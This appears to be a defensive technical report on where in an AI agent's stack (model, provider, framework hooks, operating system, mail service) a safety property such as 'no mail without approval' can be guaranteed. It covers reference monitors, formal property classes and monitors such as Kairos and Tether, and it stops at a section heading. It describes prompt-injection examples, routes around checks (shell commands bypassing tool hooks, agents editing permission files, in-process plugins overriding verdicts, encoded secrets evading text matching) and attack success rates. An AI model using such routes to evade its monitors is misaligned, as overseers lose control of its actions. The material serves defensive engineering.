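# Which layer of an AI agent can guarantee a safety property

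## The layers of an agent and what a guarantee means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. Before the agent can send an email or change a file, other software has to read that text, recognise a request in it, and pass the request to a component that can carry it out. Different companies and individuals write these pieces and update them on their own schedules. A promise such as "the agent sends nothing without approval" therefore depends on a particular piece of code, and the person relying on the promise often does not know which one.

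The pieces form a stack. A model provider runs the model's weights and serves its outputs, usually over the internet. The framework is the code that runs the agent's loop. It builds the prompt, reads the model's output and dispatches any tool calls in it. Many engineers call this code a harness, though not always in the same sense. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu Wei, 2026) studies 70 public agent projects and uses "harness" loosely for everything around the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes the open-source coding agent OpenDev, separates the scaffolding that assembles the agent before the first prompt from the harness that runs it afterwards. In this report, "framework" covers both the scaffolding and the harness.

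The host application is the program the user runs, such as an editor, a browser or a chat client, and it holds the connections to tools. One vendor often ships the host application and the framework as a single product. A wrapper is a component placed around the model or the tools to filter, check or log traffic; gateways, proxies and guardrails are all wrappers. An extension is third-party code or instructions that add abilities to the agent. The layers underneath are the operating system, which gives programs access to files and the network, and remote services such as a mail provider.

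### An editor, a web page and a mail

For example, a programmer might ask the assistant in a code editor to summarise a web page and mail the summary to a colleague. The editor reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that host applications use to find and call tools that servers offer. It has two such servers, one that fetches pages and one that sends mail, and both run as local processes on the programmer's machine. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), MCP started in this setting, with one application communicating with one local process over standard input and output. The mail server holds a credential for the programmer's account at a mail provider, and the editor's vendor advertises that no mail goes out without the user's approval.

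Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP. The host is the application, which creates the connections, enforces consent requirements and keeps the full conversation. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so the editor contains two clients. A server exposes tools, and may be a small program on the user's own laptop. By design, a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The mail server therefore receives a recipient, a subject and a body. This is good for privacy, but the mail server has no way to check whether the user asked for an email.

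The word "host" is ambiguous. Network engineers use it for any machine on a network, and people who buy AI services use "model host" for the company that runs the model. Someone who reads "the host enforces consent" in the second sense will look for the control at the wrong company. The terms "model provider" and "host application" avoid this confusion.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the assistant has already fetched the page. What remains is the call that sends the mail.

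The framework first assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the text of the web page and a description of each tool. The tool descriptions come from the servers. In the Model Context Protocol, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema for its arguments (*Tools*, 2026). The list can change later. So whoever wrote the mail server and whoever wrote the web page have each written part of the prompt.

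The model provider's machines generate output from the prompt. In this case, the output includes a request to call a tool named `send_mail` with a recipient, a subject and a body. Nothing has happened outside the agent yet. The framework parses the output and extracts the tool's name and arguments, which an ordinary program then handles as data.

The editor then checks permissions by comparing the call with its rules, and may show the user a dialog (MCP only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call). In OpenDev, as Bui describes it, the user can set approval to manual, semi-automatic or automatic, rules match commands by pattern or prefix, and permissions can persist. Users can also install hooks, small scripts that run before a tool and can block the call or alter its arguments. The order of these steps matters because if a hook alters the arguments after the dialog, the mail that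 is sent differs from the one the user approved.

The client then sends a `tools/call` message to the mail server. For servers reached over HTTP, the July 2026 revision announced in Model Context Protocol (2026) puts the method and the tool's name into headers, so that a gateway can authorise a call without opening its body. Such a gateway can easily block `send_mail` altogether, but those two headers don't show whether the recipient is the colleague or a stranger. The protocol also lets a server's author copy chosen arguments into headers, but it advises against doing so with personal data, which presumably includes an email address. None of this applies in the example, because the servers are local and no HTTP gateway is in the path.

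The mail server's code now runs and makes a system call to request a network connection, which the operating system allows or refuses. The mail provider receives the request, checks the credential and delivers the message. Delivery is the effect, meaning a change outside the agent that the agent cannot undo alone. The server then returns a result, perhaps "Message sent", and the framework adds that text to the next prompt. The server's author chose the text, so a dishonest server could send two emails and report only one.

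| Step | Who wrote the code | Who can change it | Information available there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | Editor vendor | Editor vendor; the user, through settings | The whole conversation, the page's text, all tool descriptions |
| Model output | Model provider | Model provider | The prompt and nothing else |
| Parsing | Editor vendor | Editor vendor | The model's output and the tool schemas |
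| Permission check | Editor vendor | Editor vendor; the user; any extension inside the editor's process | Tool name, arguments, conversation, the user's answer |
| Dispatch to the server | Editor vendor | Editor vendor; the operator of any gateway | Tool name and arguments |
| Work inside the server | Server author | Server author, with any update | Arguments and the mail credential |
| System call | Operating system vendor | That vendor; the machine's administrator | Which process is asking, the network address, mostly encrypted bytes |
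| Remote service | Mail provider | Mail provider | Account, recipients and full message, but no sign of whether a person approved it |
| Result returned | Server author (the text); editor vendor (the code that inserts it) | Both | Whatever text the server returns |

An enforcement point is a place in this stack where code can allow, hold, change or refuse a step before its effect occurs. Several rows qualify, but the full message and the user's answer are available together only at the permission check, so that is the natural place to enforce the vendor's promise. It is harder to determine whether enforcement there can guarantee what the vendor promised.

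### Prompt injection

An attacker may have written the web page in the prompt. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, white text on a white background might tell the assistant to copy the mail to a second address. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why prompt injection may have no equivalent to the fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a form field. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can pass the field's contents in a form that the engine will never execute. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training a model to favour its user's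 instructions, or marking the untrusted text, tries to add a boundary that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that designers should put more of their effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds.

### Guarantees and mitigations

A guarantee is a property that holds on every run, whatever the model outputs, as long as stated assumptions hold. A mitigation makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Vendors routinely describe mitigations as guarantees, and mitigations now test well enough to make that mistake tempting.

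Some of those numbers come from a large public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran with several AI laboratories and two government institutes, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page, and in nearly every scenario had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. Every model failed at least sometimes. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could read the preceding conversation before writing their text, which real attackers usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.

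A rate of 0.5% sounds small. But successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.005, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63.

This is a simplification, because real attempts are not independent and some attackers are much better than others. But it shows why a low success rate per attempt offers little assurance when an agent reads hostile pages all day.

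Newer models and wrappers have lowered the rates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic figures showing that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. For its successor, Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports zero successes across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a more general test. These are large improvements, but zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that attackers draw their scenarios from the same pool as the testers, which they don't. Discussing 6,000 injection attempts that had all failed, the developer Simon Willison (2026) similarly argued that training seems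 to make attacks far harder, but that the failures guarantee nothing against a more sophisticated attacker. Willison still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

Mitigations can still be useful. If the user can undo a harm, a low rate of it may be enough. A guarantee, on the other hand, protects the user only when its assumptions hold. For example, "No mail leaves without a click, provided that no other program holds the mail credential" is a sound guarantee, but it is useless on a machine where another program holds that credential.

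### The reference monitor

The standard account of what an enforcement point needs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The study assumes that one of the users is malicious and can run any program. It proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. The reference monitor must meet three requirements.

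The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because whoever can alter it can switch it off. Every reference must invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these demands to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran without that confinement, so some references escaped the check. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The system also failed to resist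 tampering, since testers had already broken in several times.

Agents fail in similar places. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on OpenClaw, an always-on personal agent, and two related agents. OpenClaw loads plugins into the same process as the code that mediates tool calls. Malicious plugins succeeded 100% of the time on every platform without hardening, with all five models tested. A well-behaved model does not help once hostile code shares a process with the check. The check must also be small enough to analyse completely. A large language model is not, so a second model that reviews the first one's tool calls can only be a mitigation, however well it scores.

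*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the second demand its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper extended it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers tend to forget it. For an agent, complete mediation means that every path to an effect passes through the enforcement point. The editor's permission check may handle every `send_mail` call correctly and still miss mail that the assistant sends through a command line or that the mail server sends by itself with the credential it holds.

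Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does. If the programmer clicks it for a mail to the colleague, the approval may cover every recipient from then on, depending on how the vendor wrote the rule. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a mechanism should list what it permits and refuse the rest. An omission from that list makes the agent refuse something legitimate, and the user complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and in normal use nobody notices. OpenDev's safety layers include a list of forbidden actions, for dangerous command patterns.

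Current agents are some way from this standard. Moderate isolation was common in Hu Wei's 70 projects, but auditing strong enough to give high assurance was rare.

### The order of work

Anyone who wants to assign a guarantee to a layer, or to judge someone else's guarantee, must first state the property precisely. "No mail without approval" could mean that the user approves the recipient, the exact text, or only the use of the tool, and each version would need different code to enforce it. The next step is to find the layer that can stop the action and has the information needed to decide when to do so. The end-to-end argument addresses a related problem in network design. The chosen layer must then meet Anderson's three demands in the product as it runs, including its saved permissions and extensions.

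Often no single layer can guarantee the property. The editor knows what the user approved, but only the mail provider handles every mail from the account, so someone has to work out whether their separate rules together guarantee the property or leave a gap. Testing comes last, has to be repeated whenever one of the parties in the table ships an update, and cannot replace the earlier work. Anderson's panel had watched teams of hired attackers break into every system they tried, but it wrote that if a team ever failed, one could state only that the security of the system was unknown.

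## Stating a safety property so that a layer can enforce it

The editor's vendor could promise that no mail goes out without approval, that every approved mail goes out, or that private files never influence what a mail contains. A monitor, which is code that watches an agent's steps and can intervene, can enforce the first promise exactly. It cannot enforce the second, and it can enforce the third only by also refusing legitimate mail. These differences come from the wording of the promises, so a better-engineered monitor would not remove them.

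### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of steps that an agent takes, and a property divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat every run as infinite, repeating the last state of a run that ends. Write σ for a run and σ_i for its first i steps. P is a safety property if

for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σ_i followed by any continuation β is also outside P.

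Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. Sending mail without approval is such a violation, because the agent cannot take back a delivered message.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps α has some continuation β for which αβ is in P. "Every approved mail goes out" is an example. However long a mail has waited in the queue, it could still leave at the next step, so an observer can never declare the promise broken. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can split a mixed promise, such as "the assistant asks first and then sends the mail", and look for a way to enforce the safety part.

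A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, though not necessarily an enforceable one. For example, "Every approved mail goes out within 60 seconds" is visibly violated as soon as 60 seconds pass and an approved mail has not gone out.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before a bad one. Firewalls and most operating system checks are of this type. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps taken so far in the current run, not on what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

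For this type of monitor to enforce a policy, the policy must meet three requirements. Whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run alone. If the monitor rejects the beginning of a run, every continuation must be unacceptable too. The monitor must also be able to reject any unacceptable run after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet all three requirements, so the monitor cannot enforce any other kind of policy.

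It cannot enforce every safety property either. In the 60-second example, the monitor can stop the agent, but it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about access to a shared resource, and notes that the policy becomes enforceable if the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds. The monitor can then halt the program before it exceeds the limit. If the mail promise used a step limit, halting the agent would keep the promise even though the mail never went out, because a vendor can keep any safety promise with a product that does nothing.

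A monitor may also enforce a stricter policy than the one the designer wants, because ruling out more runs never violates a safety property. However, the stricter policy also stops some legitimate runs.

### An automaton for the mail promise

Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata. The automaton reads each step before the program takes it, and if its current state has no transition for that step, the monitor stops the program. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, which has no transition for sending.

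The automaton for the mail promise uses a strict reading of "approval", in which each approval by the user covers one complete message and lets the agent send it once. Let m be the whole message, including the account, all recipients, the subject, the body and any attachments. The automaton's state is a list A, initially empty, of messages that the user has approved and the agent has not yet sent.

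| Next step | Condition | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| approve(m) | The user clicked "approve" in the editor's own dialog | Add m to A |
| withdraw(m) | The user cancelled | Remove m from A |
| send(m) | m is in A | Allow the step and remove m from A |
| send(m) | m is not in A | Refuse the step |
| Any other step | None | Allow the step and leave A as it is |

A run violates the property at the first send(m) that has no unused approval for exactly m. Suppose the programmer approves the summary for the colleague, and a hook then adds a hidden copy to a second address. This changes the message to m′, which is not in A, so the monitor blocks it.

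Under a looser reading, the user approves only the use of the mail tool. A is then a single yes-or-no value, and the first click sets it to yes. The altered mail and every later one go through.

Under the strict version, if the connection drops after the provider has accepted the message but before it confirms, a retry needs a second approval. This seems acceptable for mail, since an extra dialog is a smaller nuisance than a duplicate message.

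Schneider warns that such an automaton captures the requirement only if its "send" step covers every way of sending, which again requires complete mediation. Text from the model must also never be able to produce the "approve" step.

Asking a language model to do the translation is risky. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identified this step as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That is limited evidence, and planning languages differ from automata, but it is reason enough for a person to test the automaton on a few example runs, as Schneider suggests, before anyone relies on it.

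### Holding actions back

Besides stopping a program, a monitor can suppress an action and insert it later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call such monitors edit automata in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They require the monitor to be sound, meaning that the program's observable behavior always obeys the property, and transparent, meaning that the monitor leaves acceptable runs unchanged.

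An edit automaton reports to the program that its actions succeeded while holding them back, then releases them once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. For example, a company might require any agent that acts to eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this, because the first action makes the run unacceptable until the record appears, and stopping there would also block runs that would later have included the record. An edit automaton holds every action until the agent writes the record, then releases them all. If the agent never writes it, none of the actions take effect, which the policy also allows.

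Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal" property, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and the monitor can decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties, but termination is not.

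The method also works only for actions that a monitor can fake. The paper gives email as a counterexample, because a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. It can still hold an email if the agent does not need a reply, as with the summary for the colleague.

### Kairos

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents on this principle. In their main example, a coding agent reads instructions on a web page to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many honest projects give this instruction, but so do attackers, so a monitor that must decide immediately will often be wrong. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and Kairos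 then also discards the hook.

The agent runs unmodified inside a small virtual machine. Its file changes go to a separate layer that leaves the real project untouched, and its network traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts it. For each effect, the monitor works through a short procedure:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, refuse it.
2. If the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source, and its data may go to that destination, release it.
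3. Otherwise, defer it.

A deferred file change stays in the separate layer. A deferred request waits at the proxy while the agent receives a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, it has to wait for the decision. A "decision oracle", either a person or a language model, releases or refuses what the monitor deferred, but it can never override a refusal.

Kairos guarantees what Hempel and colleagues call confinement, which means that every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no refused effect is visible outside. This holds even if the model is fully hostile, assuming that the monitored channels are the only ones, the model provider does not collude with the attacker, and the isolation layer and the monitor work correctly. Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. The policy identifies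 trusted and sensitive values by matching text, so an agent that deliberately encodes a secret can get it past the check.

The team therefore used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases in simulated applications, to measure how often the decisions were right. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with Kairos. When no attack was present, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before it reads untrusted data, allowed only 0.2% of attacks but completed 38.0% of tasks. When the team made Kairos refuse everything it would have deferred, attack success hardly changed, but task completion fell to 42.7%. Holding effects therefore kept the agent useful, while the fixed policy provided most of the security.

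The results were weaker on harder tests. Against an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks exploited tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. On open-ended tasks under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of its work, compared with 55.5% undefended, partly because later steps depended on effects that Kairos was still holding.

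A bigger reason for caution about these figures is that the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the team connected Kairos to them through an adapter instead of the virtual machine. The benchmarks therefore tested the policy and the oracle, and the results are little evidence about the boundary. The adapter also gave the monitor named tool calls, whereas only file operations and web requests are visible at the real boundary. This is an example of the semantic gap, the difference between what is visible at a low layer and what a property is about.

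Kairos would not enforce the mail promise by default, because when the task names the address and the data is public, it releases the mail without asking anyone. An operator could make the user the oracle and leave the mail provider off the policy's list of known parties. The monitor would then defer every request made to the provider, and the user would have to rule on all of them, including those that only read mail.

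### Alignment Contracts

The mail automaton works only if its input arrives as well-defined events such as send(m). *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) examines what that assumption involves. The agents in the paper test websites for security holes, so they must attack some targets and leave all others alone. In the running example, the agent may send up to 10,000 GET and HEAD requests in total to subdomains of one site, and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

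A typed mediation layer turns each attempted effect into a record with fixed fields, such as the destination, port, method and size of a network request. The monitor allows the request only if the target is in scope, the contract permits this kind of effect, no rule forbids it, the budget is not exhausted, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. If an in-scope page redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor refuses the request to that domain, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

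The soundness theorem states that for every finite sequence P of proposed effects,

Run_C(P) ⊨ C,

where Run_C(P) is the sequence that the monitor lets through and ⊨ means "satisfies the contract". The proof is a short induction. An empty run satisfies the contract. A refusal adds nothing to the run, and the monitor allows an effect only after checking it against everything before it. The proof makes no assumption about the model, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it.

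The Effect Observability Assumption is the difficult part, because it requires the monitor to observe every relevant effect before it happens. A deployment must show that each real effect produces a correct record, that each record reaches the monitor in time, that a refused effect cannot happen anyway, and that the records list every disclosure the contract is meant to control. Lean does not check any of these conditions. David and colleagues point out that hooks in the operating system's kernel cannot read the HTTP method inside an encrypted request, so a rule about methods needs a proxy or a tool wrapper that reads the request unencrypted. They report no measurements of a deployed system.

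The records also limit what a contract can express. The network record leaves out the content of the request, so a contract over these records could not distinguish the email the user approved from a different one to the same server. To cover email, the record would need another field, such as a cryptographic hash of the whole message. The theorem also does not cover timing patterns, the agent's intent or liveness.

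Checking a tool in advance cannot replace the monitor. David and colleagues show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever attempt a forbidden effect, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. The monitor avoids this problem because it only has to judge the next effect.

### Properties that compare runs

"Private files never influence what a mail contains" fails the first of Schneider's requirements, because no single run can show a violation. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Two runs might have the same free slots, but a busy block is an ordinary meeting in one and a confidential interview in the other. If the assistant offers different slots in the two runs, the reason for the busy block has influenced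 its message, even though each message read alone only offers a free slot.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name. A hyperproperty judges a system by the set of all runs it can produce. Pandey and colleagues write the one for the assistant as follows. For any two runs t and t′,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

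Here low is the user's request and other non-sensitive input, hi is the private context, and D selects the part of that context the agent may use, in this case the free and busy times. The agent's message is obs, and α keeps the aspects that matter to the policy. A single run always matches itself, so it always satisfies the condition. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot detect any violation. None of the six surveyed guardrails compares runs.

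Clarkson and Schneider show that if two runs are enough to prove a violation, a tester can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the pair. A language model's answers vary at random, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues conclude that comparing an agent's runs gives only statistical evidence. Some hyperproperties require that a particular further run exists. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that a monitor can never settle these from finite observation, because the missing run might still appear.

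In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule about single runs. They label private data, pass the label on to anything derived from it, and refuse to send labelled data out. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. It runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's system calls. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report but blocks the same upload command once the agent has copied a sensitive inventory into the report.

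On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule. It also excludes attacks through background programs and databases that Tether does not trace, although Tether can block all access to those programs and databases.

Tracking explicit copies would not catch the scheduling assistant, because the reason for the busy block never appears in its message. A rule against sending anything after reading private details would catch it, but would also stop the assistant from doing its job. Even a formal treatment of agents, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), uses a weaker version of the property, which allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes. More precise tracking is also slow, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the overhead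 as a barrier for agents that must respond quickly.

### Five requirements

| Requirement | Kind of property | Can a monitor enforce it? | Wording that a monitor can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Safety | Yes | Refuse any message without an unused approval of that exact message |
| No writes outside the project | Safety | Yes | Refuse any write whose final path lies outside the project folder |
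| No flow from site A to site B | Hyperproperty | Only through a stricter rule | After reading site A, send nothing to site B |
| No harmful text | Safety in form, but with no reliable test for "harmful" | No | Output nothing that contains a string on this list |
| Every task finishes | Liveness | No | Stop after 200 steps and report the task as unfinished |

The rule about writes is the easiest to enforce, because a monitor can check each write on its own, without information about the user's intentions. The word "final" is needed because a link inside the project folder can point to a file outside it.

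For the two sites, the stricter rule blocks harmless requests along with leaks. It also has to cover any notes or files the agent keeps, or the agent could read site A today and write to site B tomorrow. A less strict rule requires tracking which site each piece of text came from, which is the purpose of origin labels in browser agents.

A monitor can enforce a property only if it can decide whether a given run violates it. There is no procedure for deciding this for "no harmful text", even though it looks like a safety property because the violation occurs when the text appears and can't be undone. A classifier can lower the rate of harmful text, so it is a mitigation. Hempel and colleagues treat harm from the agent's reply text as out of scope.

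Even an edit automaton cannot make every task finish, and enforcing other rules can make finishing harder. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service-style transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Only one study supports that figure. A step limit at least ensures that the agent stops and the user finds out, but a vendor has to measure how often tasks succeed.

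## Finding the layer that controls each step

The mail automaton compares every outgoing message with a list of approved ones. That comparison could run in the editor, in a gateway, in the operating system or at the mail provider. In some of these places the agent can bypass the comparison, and in others there is no record of what the user approved.

### A four-part test

A layer can guarantee a property of a step, such as sending a mail, only if it meets four conditions:

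1. The step is visible there, in enough detail to decide whether the property allows it.
2. The layer can stop the step before its effect occurs.
3. The agent has no other route to the same effect.
4. The agent cannot alter the layer's code, rules or saved state.

Anderson required a reference monitor to be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse. The last requirement determines how confident anyone can be that a mechanism meets the first two.

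"The agent" here means the model and everything its output can trigger, including shell commands, scripts and sub-agents. The safe way to apply the test is to assume that an attacker dictates every word the model produces and check whether the conditions still hold. The answers also depend on the property. An operating system can easily enforce "no writes outside the project folder" but may lack the information to enforce "no mail without approval".

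### Model training and instructions

Every tool call starts as model output, so training and standing instructions can prevent the model from making a bad request. But an attacker's web page enters the same prompt as the vendor's instructions and can change what the model does. Training and instructions are part of the agent, so the agent can alter this control.

The model still resists injection very well in some settings, but not in others. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten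 would succeed about 86% of the time, so some of the test cases must be much harder to break than others.

Later models do better, though not on every test. Digital Applied (2026) cites the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But it describes the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to two earlier models.

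OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, as the web page in the mail example would. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that this newer model is reliable in other settings.

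Models also become less likely to follow instructions as a session goes on. In OpenDev, Bui found that after 30 or more tool calls, the model routinely broke rules it had followed reliably in the first few turns. Short reminders placed just before a decision worked better than long instructions at the start, but the model began to ignore a reminder that appeared on every turn.

None of this is a guarantee. The model also receives no information about what happens after its output, except what other software puts into the next prompt.

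### The provider's servers

The servers that run the model are a separate layer from the model. Ordinary code on these servers handles every prompt and output, and the agent cannot access it. As long as the weights stay on the servers, no output can bypass that code. The provider can therefore guarantee simple properties of generated text, such as the absence of a listed string.

Anthropic uses this position to sell one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the less capable Opus 4.8 answers queries to Fable on some topics. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. Organisations can apply for the current version of Mythos through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing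 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

A server can apply a rule about accounts exactly, so "unverified accounts get only the version with safeguards" could be a guarantee. "Nobody gets help with a cyberattack" depends on recognising such requests, so those safeguards are a mitigation, even though they run where the agent cannot avoid them.

The provider has to enforce limits on text because the user may be the one asking for the forbidden text. A filter in a framework or wrapper works only in applications that include it, and the user can switch to another application. Apart from the user, only the provider handles all the text.

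When anyone can download a model's weights, they can run it on their own machine and leave out the filter without any special skill. Refusals trained into the weights come with the download, but the user can train them away or retry a request as often as they like, unmonitored. A company that serves the same model from its own machines can still guarantee a filter for its customers, but not for copies that other people run, so a promise that "this model never outputs X" can cover at most that company's service.

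The provider's servers are of little use for guaranteeing the mail promise. The request to call `send_mail` is visible there, but the user clicks afterwards, in the editor. This changes if the provider also runs the framework. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, calls agents run this way platform-managed and says that much of the responsibility for isolation and access then shifts to the provider. The provider's framework still needs to pass the test separately.

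### Framework hooks

The framework has the most information about the mail step, because both the full message and the user's answer are available at its permission check. It can also stop the call. In OpenDev, when a hook blocks a call, neither the prompt nor the approval settings can override the block. Hooks that run after a tool work in the background, so they can record an effect but not prevent it.

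The usual weakness of a check is that the agent can perform the same action another way. A hook on `send_mail` does not run when the agent sends the same mail with a shell command. OpenDev checks shell commands, and its built-in rules against commands such as `rm -rf /` stay active whatever the user configures. But these rules match the text of a command, and a short script can delete the same files without containing that text.

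The agent may also be able to change the rules. OpenDev saves approvals in two files, one for the user and one inside the project folder. If both have a rule for the same pattern, the project's rule takes priority. An agent with ordinary write access to the project could edit the project's file unless something else protects it.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes three ways to defeat a safety library that runs in the agent's own process. Code in that process can skip the library, replace its checking function, or change its verdict to "allowed" before the framework reads it. Each takes a few lines of code and requires no bug in the library. A model that only emits tool calls cannot do any of this directly, but Niu and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw showed that a malicious plugin can.

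So a framework can guarantee approval for calls that go through its own dispatcher, provided that no hostile code runs in its process and the agent cannot write to its settings. Only measurement can show whether a particular product's approval, cancel and timeout controls work as described.

#### Removing the tool from the model's view

Bui argues that permission checks at call time should not be the primary safeguard, because a model that has a dangerous tool in its list can argue for an exception or look for gaps in the rules. OpenDev's planning mode therefore leaves the write tools off the list.

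Leaving a tool off the list given to the model probably reduces the number of attempts to use it. It is a guarantee only if the dispatcher also refuses unlisted tools, because the model can output any tool name. In planning mode, OpenDev's dispatcher refuses write operations, which enforces the restriction.

OpenDev treats external tools differently. It hides the tools of MCP servers at first to save space in the prompt, then adds them when the model searches for them. But if the model calls a hidden tool by its full name, such as `mcp__github__create_issue`, OpenDev discovers it automatically. The approval rules still apply, but an attacker's web page could give the model the name. If the agent must never use a tool, the user should disconnect the server or take away its credential.

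#### One check for several frameworks

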